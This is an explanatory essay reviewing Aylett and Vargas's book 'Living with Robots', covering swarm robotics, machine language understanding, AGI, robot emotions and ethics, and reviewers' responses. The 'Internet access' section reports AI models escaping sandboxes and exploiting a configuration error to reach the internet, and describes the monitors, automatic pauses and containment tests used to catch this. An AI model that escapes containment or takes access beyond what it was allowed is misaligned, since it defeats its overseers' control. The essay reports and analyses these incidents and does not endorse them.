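Chapter 9 covers robots that work together, with insects as the main inspiration. Ants coordinate by stigmergy, which means leaving marks in the environment that affect what others do next. An ant returning with food lays a scent trail, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. If one route to the food takes half as long as another, ants on it complete twice as many trips in the same time and lay more scent. This draws more ants to that route, so the colony ends up using the shorter one without any ant having compared the two.

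Swarm robotics, one of Vargas's research interests according to Heriot-Watt University's *Patricia A. Vargas*, applies the same principle to groups of simple robots. For example, several robots might push small pucks around a floor. Each robot's only rule is to back off and turn away when the pucks in front of it become too heavy to push. Large piles stop the robots, which leave their pucks there, and in time most of the pucks end up in one heap. The robots never exchange messages, because the piles serve the same purpose as the scent.

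This is called emergence, which means that a system does something none of its parts does alone. Hedgecock says the book demonstrates it with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to their neighbours. In the best-known example, the Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Under these rules, a row of three live cells flips to a column and back for ever, though nothing in the rules refers to rows or columns.

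Arriagada Bruneau reports that swarm researchers want to build swarm robots as cheaply and efficiently as possible and are still looking for useful applications. The chapter also separates cooperative robots, which act as a team, from coordinated ones, which merely collaborate. Most of the teams are teleoperated, so by the book's own definition they are not robots. The groups that run by themselves do simple things. Both facts are mildly reassuring for anyone worried about a takeover.

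### Would we be able to talk to them?

In 2021 Aylett and Vargas had a low opinion of talking machines. They wrote in their article that home speech systems work reasonably well for question and answer but otherwise "run out of steam", and they warned readers never to rely on them for emergency health information. In Chapter 12 they accept that a chatbot could be useful in a niche, such as a robot guide in a museum. According to Hedgecock, they predicted in the book that speech and language abilities would be "limited — for the foreseeable future".

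That forecast was wrong. Language models now hold long, open-ended conversations on almost any subject, and ChatGPT made this obvious to the public little more than a year after the book was published. Pinto-Bernal, Biondina and Belpaeme (2025) put such a model into a humanoid robot designed to converse with socially isolated older adults. In *Designing Social Robots with LLMs for Engaging Human Interaction*, they credit language models with making natural, open-ended spoken interaction with robots possible.

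Other researchers have tried similar combinations. *Social Robots as Creative Partners* (2026) compared a brainstorming robot that ran on a language model with one operated by a hidden person (a "Wizard of Oz" set-up). It concluded that language models could make social robots autonomous creative partners. In 2021, a hidden operator would have been the obvious way to get good conversation out of a robot. *A Replicable Robotics Awareness Method Using LLM-Enabled Robotics Interaction* (Prieto, Gopee and colleagues, 2026) describes growing interest in language models as the interface between people and robots generally.

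Some of the old difficulty remains when a robot talks with someone in a room. *Between reality and delusion* (Irfan, Kuoppamäki and colleagues, 2025), a study of companion robots for older adults, points out that developers usually train and evaluate language models on text. A robot also has to handle speech, which can mean picking out a voice from the noise of a television or judging whether a pause means the speaker has finished. So the forecast has proved a little more accurate for robots than for software, but "limited" no longer describes either.

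There is a separate dispute about whether these systems understand what they produce. According to Arriagada Bruneau, the book's view is that chatbots manipulate the forms of language without understanding it. Chapter 12 discusses the question through three thinkers.

The mathematician Alan Turing proposed treating skill in conversation as evidence that a machine can think. In his test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge can't reliably tell which is which.

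The philosopher John Searle rejected this with his Chinese Room thought experiment. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to match the characters by shape and send other characters back. His answers convince them that he is fluent, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program, however well, is not enough for understanding.

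One objection, called the robot reply, is that the program would understand if it controlled a robot with cameras and arms, because its words would then be connected to things. This objection comes naturally to anyone who thinks that intelligence depends on a body. Searle answered that the cameras would only send the man more symbols to look up. If he is right, giving a language model a body would not settle whether it understands.

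Ludwig Wittgenstein held that words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called language games. When a builder calls "Slab!" and an assistant brings one, knowing the word means knowing how to use it and respond to it. Hertzberg (2020), in *Can Robots Learn to Talk?*, uses Wittgenstein to criticise the common idea that people become speakers by connecting signs with objects. For Hertzberg, a speaker is someone who can express themselves in words. Correctly naming every object in a room would not be enough to make a robot a speaker in this sense.

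Others shared the book's doubts at the time. In *Meaning making with artificial interlocutors and risks of language technology*, a talk given a month before the book's publication, Bender (2021) argued that people quickly imagine a mind behind any language they encounter, while artificial agents have at best a limited capacity to intend to communicate. This resembles Aylett's point about movement, except that fluent words, rather than motion, set off the social response.

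Language models have made the question harder to avoid. The philosopher Connolly sets out the problem in *Conversations with Chatbots*. Nothing in the models' design gives a good reason to credit them with intentions, beliefs or knowledge, but theories of conversation rely heavily on those capacities, and chatbots converse well. Either chatbots are not really conversing, or the theories need revision.

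The man in Searle's room already gives perfect answers, so no improvement in performance could refute Searle's argument, and the argument is a poor basis for predicting what machines will be able to do. Aylett and Vargas wrote in their article that speech systems get questions badly wrong because they have "no real language understanding". Language models show that a machine can answer very well whether or not it understands in Searle's sense.

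### Skill without a body

The contrast between chess and the real world still applies to robots. *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (Robohub, 2026), by Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University, notes that a machine may play chess but struggle to pick up an unfamiliar household object. It adds that systems trained to copy human behaviour can reproduce an action without understanding its purpose. That would help explain why robots replan badly, because a robot that doesn't know what an action is for cannot choose a substitute when the action fails.

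Deep Blue is a poor model for AI in general, however. Its programmers built it only to play chess, whereas language models learn from text about nearly everything, and their skills carry over even to controlling robots.

AI agents have also weakened the premise about replanning. An agent is a program in which a model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching files or running code. When a step fails, the agent can read the error message and try something else, and it can usually undo a mistake. A robot at the locked kitchen door faces the same kind of problem, but robots often get no error message and have no way to undo a mistake.

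Hacking is a good test because computer networks are messy too, full of forgotten accounts and faulty settings that no rulebook lists. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach "Critical", a threshold for dangerous hacking ability on OpenAI's own risk scale. By November, OpenAI had given that rating to two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, according to EconoTimes's *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

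Aylett and Vargas can still say that this is not intelligence as living creatures have it. But that only settles how to use the word "intelligence", whereas a system's danger depends on what it can do.

Care for older people shows how unevenly the abilities of robots and AI have developed. Galvez Trigo and Willis describe a pilot scheme in south-west England in which AI personas talk through an app with older people who live alone. West Berkshire Council has tried robotic pets in its care homes, but neither the pets nor the personas can help someone up after a fall.

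### Internet access

Of the five arguments, the one about the internet has held up worst. It depends on machines being unable to interpret what they find online, but a language model can read a web page and use it to answer a question or write a program. It also depends on the internet being a kind of library, but a program can act there too, without a body, by logging in to servers, sending messages or running code on other people's computers.

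OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows the risk. In July there was a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In August, OpenAI paused work on its most advanced models after an unreleased one escaped its sandbox, the isolated computing environment meant to contain it (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*).

OpenAI's second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, and the company described it in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November. According to EconoTimes, monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models while it investigated and closed the gap.

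OpenAI now trains these models without live internet access, as Campbell (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. If a research model gets online anyway, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically. Staff can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of ordering a halt. OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of its own models try to break out. It does not claim that the barriers are impossible to breach.

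Most of this comes from OpenAI itself, but a company has little reason to invent its own security failures. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI, alleging that its agents escaped testing environments in at least 80 incidents.

Aylett and Vargas may still be right about goals. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that internet access gave the model grander aims, and the model may have exploited the error simply as a shortcut in an assigned task. Their conclusion about danger no longer holds for AI in general, because a capable system can do a lot of damage in pursuit of a small goal. It still holds for a robot vacuum cleaner, but it may not hold for a robot that runs on a language model, since the model may be able to act online as well as through the robot's body.

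OpenAI lets employees use a model with access to the internet and company systems once the model has passed tests of its behaviour and of the monitors' ability to detect unsafe actions.

### AGI and the singularity

The claim that researchers have no idea how to build AGI was common in 2021, but the reasons for it were weak. Engineers built working steam engines long before physicists had a theory of heat, so the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence need not stop anyone from building it. Builders also don't have to reproduce the human nervous system. Language models gained their abilities through huge-scale training of networks that only loosely resemble the brain.

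Researchers now have at least one serious idea, which is to train large models on very broad data and then use reinforcement learning to improve them at long tasks. Some people dismiss the results, including Steven Pemberton. In *There's No I in AI* (2026), a talk from an introductory AI course at Oxford, he calls current AI a "clever use of language" that leads people to think it is intelligent, and cites its blunders as evidence. The blunders are real, and checking a model's answers is good advice, but a model that finds a way through a faulty security barrier has done more than appear intelligent.

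For robots, the book's claim is stronger. Nobody has built one that combines the breadth of a language model with reliable hands.

In their brief attack on the singularity in chapter 6, Aylett and Vargas also criticise transhumanism, the belief that technology can transform human bodies and minds. They mock the hope of becoming a super-cyborg species, "the bionic man", and add that "somehow it always does seem to be 'man.'"

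The joke does not answer the main argument for a singularity. In that argument, people build a machine that is better than they are at designing machines, it designs a better one, and the process repeats. The early stages hardly require bodies, because much of AI research is writing code and running experiments on computers. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI now rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement. That rating does not establish that runaway improvement will follow, since chips, electricity and slow experiments could limit it, but the question needs a longer answer than the book gives.

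Noel Sharkey, who wrote the book's foreword, has extended the book's reassurance about robots to AI as a whole. In the Science Media Centre's 2023 *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI*, Sharkey said that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one" and pointed instead to inaccurate and prejudiced systems in policing and job interviews. Those harms are real. OpenAI's incidents fall far short of a threat to humanity, but they are evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of an AI system, as people who fear such a threat had warned.

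## Emotions, morals and responsibility, and what reviewers said

In chapters 10 and 13 of *Living with Robots*, Aylett and Vargas say that robots could not have feelings or morals. They still think people have something to fear from robots, but they blame the people who build, buy and deploy them.

### Modelling an emotion

An imaginary robot pet shows how a machine can model fear without feeling it. Its software stores a number between 0 and 1. A loud bang adds 0.8, and the number then loses a tenth of its value every second. While it is above 0.5, the robot backs under the sofa and ignores invitations to play. After one bang, the robot comes out in five seconds. If a second bang follows two seconds after the first, the number reaches its maximum of 1, and the robot stays under the sofa for another seven seconds.

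The number does some of what fear does for an animal, by preserving a trace of recent events and changing the robot's priorities. But "fear" is only the engineer's name for it, and the robot would behave the same way if the number were called something else. Rosalind Picard, who founded MIT's Affective Computing research group, makes a similar point about the robot dog Aibo in MIT School of Engineering's *Can we make robots that experience emotions?* Aibo looks happy when its owner comes home and sad after a scolding, but it is only matching inputs to outputs.

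According to Arriagada Bruneau, Aylett and Vargas reject two common views about giving robots emotions. Some people want robots to stay purely rational because they think emotion only gets in the way of reasoning. Others think emotion is what makes us human and that robots shouldn't have it. Aylett and Vargas argue that neither view fits how emotion and reason interact in people, or how engineers can put emotion into a robot.

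There is good evidence against the first view. The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient who still did well on intelligence tests after brain surgery but had lost much of his emotional response. He could spend a whole afternoon deciding how to sort some papers. A robot with a low battery, a half-finished chore and a person calling it also needs a way to set priorities, and a few numbers like the pet's can do that with little computation. Modelling fear in a robot also takes nothing away from human emotion, because engineers can copy what an emotion does without copying the experience.

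Recognising people's emotions is a separate skill, and Hedgecock reports that the book called it "still some way off". Language models now readily detect distress or anger in text, but a home robot also has to read faces and posture.

It is harder to decide whether robots should have emotions at all. In *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, Scheutz argues that people expect humanlike machines to respond to their feelings, so complex machines that can't will inevitably cause harm. But a machine with genuine emotions could suffer. Aylett and Vargas can avoid this dilemma if modelled emotion is enough to prevent the harm. Even then, a convincing model may persuade a lonely owner that the robot cares.

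Aylett and Vargas have a weaker argument when they say that machines *cannot* feel. The imaginary pet surely feels nothing, but that doesn't show that no machine could. To show that, they would need an account of what feeling requires and why no machine could have it, and there is no agreed account.

### Rules without ethics

Aylett and Vargas write that engineers can program machines with rules about ethical actions, but that the machines "cannot be ethical". In the same article, they imagine a robot version of the walker-trolley that many older people with mobility problems use to move a drink from the kitchen to the sitting room. They suggest that it could help its owner around the home and remind them to take their medication.

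Suppose the trolley's engineers add a rule against prompting for a second dose within six hours. The trolley might follow this rule more reliably than a tired nurse would. But the engineers did the ethical thinking when they chose six hours, and if that figure harms someone, they or their company should answer for it.

In Chapter 13, Aylett and Vargas generalise from this kind of case. They treat robots as human artifacts and write that "People have morals; and machines do not" (quoted by Arriagada Bruneau). They object to attributing "degrees of humanness" to machines that don't have them. They argue that talk of robot morals or rights shifts responsibility from the makers to the machine.

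A group of British experts had already turned a similar position into rules. Their five principles of robotics became policy at the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, in 2011. Joanna Bryson (2016), in *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, summarises them. Bryson is a computer scientist who helped write the principles:

1. Robots are tools with many uses, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
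2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.
3. Robots are products, and their makers must design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artifacts, and their designers should not deceive vulnerable users about that.
5. It should always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is for a car.

The fourth principle was the hardest to word, because therapy robots work partly by seeming alive. The group decided it was enough for the buyer to be able to find out how the robot's "mind" works. Under this compromise, a care home may give the robot seal Paro to a resident who believes it is real, as long as the manager who bought it knows it is a robot.

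### What Aylett and Vargas do fear

Aylett and Vargas are most worried about weapons that choose their own targets. In their article, they imagine free-flying drones that decide who is a terrorist and then kill them. Campaigners say such weapons have already been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza, as Stanciuc reported in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (2026).

International talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the countries agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Government experts will report back in 2028. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that the resulting rules could be legally binding or optional.

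If such a drone kills a wedding guest by mistake, the programmer, the commander and the government can all blame the machine. Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, sees no technological reason to expect moral agency from "an autonomous mobile gun" when nobody expects it from a cash machine or a dishwasher. The gun is more dangerous, but that does not make it morally responsible for what it does.

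Aylett and Vargas worry about care robots that replace human carers instead of supporting them. Bryson adds that people may come to prefer robots because they are less demanding company. Someone who does something stupid in front of a robot can delete the event from its memory, or switch the robot off when tired of it. But she accepts that isolated older people are healthier with a responsive animal such as a dog, so a robot companion might also do some people good. A robot that visits someone who would otherwise see nobody is easier to defend than one that lets a care home cut its staff.

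Aylett and Vargas also complain about automated decisions that let organisations avoid responsibility, which they sum up as "the computer said No". Organisations can do this without advanced AI. Bryson's example is an unstaffed railway station. Its machines may sell tickets in more languages than a clerk could, but when a train fails to make its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to order a taxi for a passenger with a flight to catch. The railway company saves a salary, and passengers stop expecting the help a person could have given.

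The book is less alarming about work than the usual predictions. In their article, Aylett and Vargas reject the idea that robots will take everyone's jobs within fifteen years. They say that people still do all fiddly assembly work, and they expect specialised robots to make it less arduous. They also point out that cleaners are more skilled than people often assume.

Aylett and Vargas object to how the gains from higher productivity are shared. In a passage that Publishers Weekly quotes, they ask why those gains have led to more inequality and insecure work instead of a four-day week. For example, a worker who makes 20 parts a day makes 100 in five days. If a robot helper raises that to 25 a day, the worker can make 100 in four days. The employer could then give the worker the fifth day off on full pay, or keep the five-day week and sell 125 parts, and the robot's design doesn't determine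 which.

This argument does not depend on robots being clumsy, so it has held up better than the book's technical forecasts. But the expectation that robots will mostly be helpers holds only if robots stay clumsy. If a robot can do nearly the whole job, the worker has much less power to bargain for a share of the gain.

### Why couldn't a machine have morals?

Arriagada Bruneau objects that Aylett and Vargas never explain why machines do not or could not have morals. She says they treat this as a matter of misattribution and do not engage with the question in the chapter's title.

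She is right about the gap. If crediting robots with morals lets manufacturers escape blame, that is a good reason not to do it, but it does not show that robots lack morals. One of Bryson's own examples compares blaming a robot with blaming a few "bad apples" among the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees. She argues that ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. Yet the privates were capable of moral choice, so a subordinate can have morals without relieving anyone above them of responsibility.

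The argument is even weaker against robot rights. Philosophers distinguish a moral agent, who can be responsible for what it does, from a moral patient, to whom others have obligations. A dog is a moral patient, so the law protects it from cruelty, but if it bites a child, the owner is held responsible. Giving robots similar protection might be foolish for other reasons, but it wouldn't by itself free a manufacturer from responsibility.

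Aylett and Vargas could try to fill the gap with chapter 10. If machines cannot feel, they cannot care what happens to anyone, and so perhaps they cannot be moral. This argument depends on the unproven claim that no machine could ever feel. Philosophy Now's *Will Robots Need Their Own Ethics* describes another option, the conservative view that robots can never have genuine moral status because they lack a biological structure. Its defenders would have to explain why biology matters.

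Bryson has a better reply, because she does not claim that moral machines are impossible. In her 2016 paper she defines a moral action by three conditions:

1. The agent has more than one possible action in the situation.
2. Its society considers at least one of these more socially beneficial than the others.
3. The agent can recognise which action society approves of, and act on that information.

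By this definition even a pet can be good or bad, and Bryson says there is "no question" that people can program or train machines to recognise acceptable actions and take that into account. She is concerned with whether anyone should build a machine that would choose the worse action "of its own volition". That description would make sense only if the builders hid how the machine makes decisions so thoroughly that nobody could predict them, and people could influence it only by punishing it. She does not think training a neural network hides enough, since the principles of the training are well understood.

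People decide whether to build a robot and what goals to give it, so making it a moral agent or patient is, in Bryson's words, "an intentional and avoidable action". She thinks avoiding it would be the most ethical choice, though she admits this is debatable. In the earlier chapter she applies the same thinking to design, arguing that builders should back up a robot's memory and make its body replaceable so that nobody ever hesitates over whether to save a person or a robot from a burning building.

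This version correctly treats the point about blame as a drawback of one way of building and describing machines. Aylett and Vargas could adopt it and keep nearly all their practical advice, giving up only the claim about what machines can never be.

Bryson wrote in 2016 that people have "perfect control over when and how a robot is created", which is hard to say of a robot that runs on a large language model, because developers often discover such a model's behaviour by testing it. Her answer is that unexpected behaviour does not reduce the designers' duty to watch for it and account for it. Similarly, a driver whose car kills a child may be guilty of negligence or manslaughter without having intended any harm. Her view of responsibility therefore still holds, but her claim that builders can always leave out suffering and ambition is harder to defend, since people who can't fully predict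 a system may not know what they have left out.

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen defend a rival view in *Moral Machines* (2008). They argue that machines increasingly make unsupervised choices that affect people, so engineers should make them sensitive to moral considerations. They think engineers can do this without first settling whether a machine could be a full moral agent.

Wallach and Allen distinguish "operational morality", where designers foresee situations and decide what the machine should do, from "functional morality", where the machine itself can assess some of what matters morally. The medication trolley shows why functional morality might be useful. If its owner refuses tablets, a trolley with operational morality might call a nurse after every second refusal, because its designers chose that rule. One with functional morality would weigh the danger of missing the drug against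 the owner's right to refuse it. It might call a nurse at once if the owner refused a heart drug, but do nothing if the owner refused a vitamin. Engineers could build this ability by writing principles into the software, training it on examples, or both.

Bryson cites *Moral Machines* when she criticises the suggestion that robots might make more ethical decisions than humans in some battlefield situations. She is happy for AI to improve human decisions, but says "we should never be talking about machines taking ethical decisions". The disagreement is partly about the word "ethical". A trolley that distinguishes heart drugs from vitamins is safer than one that doesn't, whatever we call the difference, and the manufacturer can be fully liable for either. Bryson's warning matters most when a manufacturer or an army uses the word "ethical" to avoid that liability.

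The roboticist Alan Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, distinguishes robot ethics, which is for the humans who make and use robots, from machine ethics, which is for the robots themselves. Winfield, who also contributed to the British principles, considers robot ethics much more urgent. His distinction helps explain what goes wrong in chapter 13. The chapter's title, "Could a robot have morals?", is a question about machine ethics, but Aylett and Vargas mainly discuss robot ethics.

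### What reviewers said

Reviewers mostly agreed the book is a clear and wide-ranging introduction. Publishers Weekly called it well researched and said it covered "an impressive amount of ground". Hedgecock found its explanations clear and free of jargon, and Arriagada Bruneau recommended it as an excellent introduction for anyone interested in how robots work. In October 2021, the Lifeboat Foundation's blog reposted an unsigned review headed "An Excellent Non-Technical Overview Of Robotics". The review called the book the best of three MIT Press had recently sent the reviewer, and recommended it to business managers as well as general readers.

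Reviewers were less sure how easy the book is to read. Publishers Weekly thought that "occasional textbookish explanations" slowed it down. In NetGalley's *Member Reviews*, written by readers who received free advance copies, one reader with no science background had feared a dry book but found it engaging, while another called the language dense and advised reading it in sections. Hedgecock wanted a diagram or two in the passage on cellular automata, a fair request, since those patterns are much easier to see than to describe.

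Hedgecock's main criticism was that the book's reassurances depend on its focus on the very near future. He contrasted the book with the views of Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist who was so alarmed by the pace and direction of AI research that he demanded international regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. The contrast is weak on weapons, because Aylett and Vargas also call them a threat. But Hedgecock was right about timing, as the failure of the book's forecast about language soon showed.

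The October 2021 reviewer had narrower complaints. The reviewer thought the book paid too much attention to humanoid robots, though this would probably make it more interesting to a broad audience, and that the chapter on appearance was weaker than the others. The reviewer also found the definition of a robot too restrictive because it excludes early factory machines, and argued that getting a machine to repeat complex operations was new at the time, so those machines "definitely deserve the name". This is reasonable as a point about history and ordinary usage, but Aylett and Vargas need a definition that separates machines that can cope with change from those that can't.

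The same reviewer joked that one of the book's robots, a humanoid that gives out information in a shopping centre, sounded like "an overgrown tablet computer with wheels", and wondered how it met the book's definition of a robot. The definition doesn't require a robot to pick things up, so the humanoid could meet it by noticing a shopper and rolling over to help.

Reviewers disagreed most about the ethics. Publishers Weekly said that Aylett and Vargas approached the implications of technology "with nuance", and Hedgecock praised their ethical insights and their call for citizens and scientists to work together. Arriagada Bruneau, who works in applied ethics, thought that the last chapter lacked depth and range and that its criticism of other views was simplistic and perhaps unfair. She also called the brief treatment of the singularity and transhumanism a missed opportunity. Winfield's distinction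 explains much of this split, because Hedgecock was praising what the book says about the people who make and use robots, whereas Arriagada Bruneau wanted an answer about the robots themselves.
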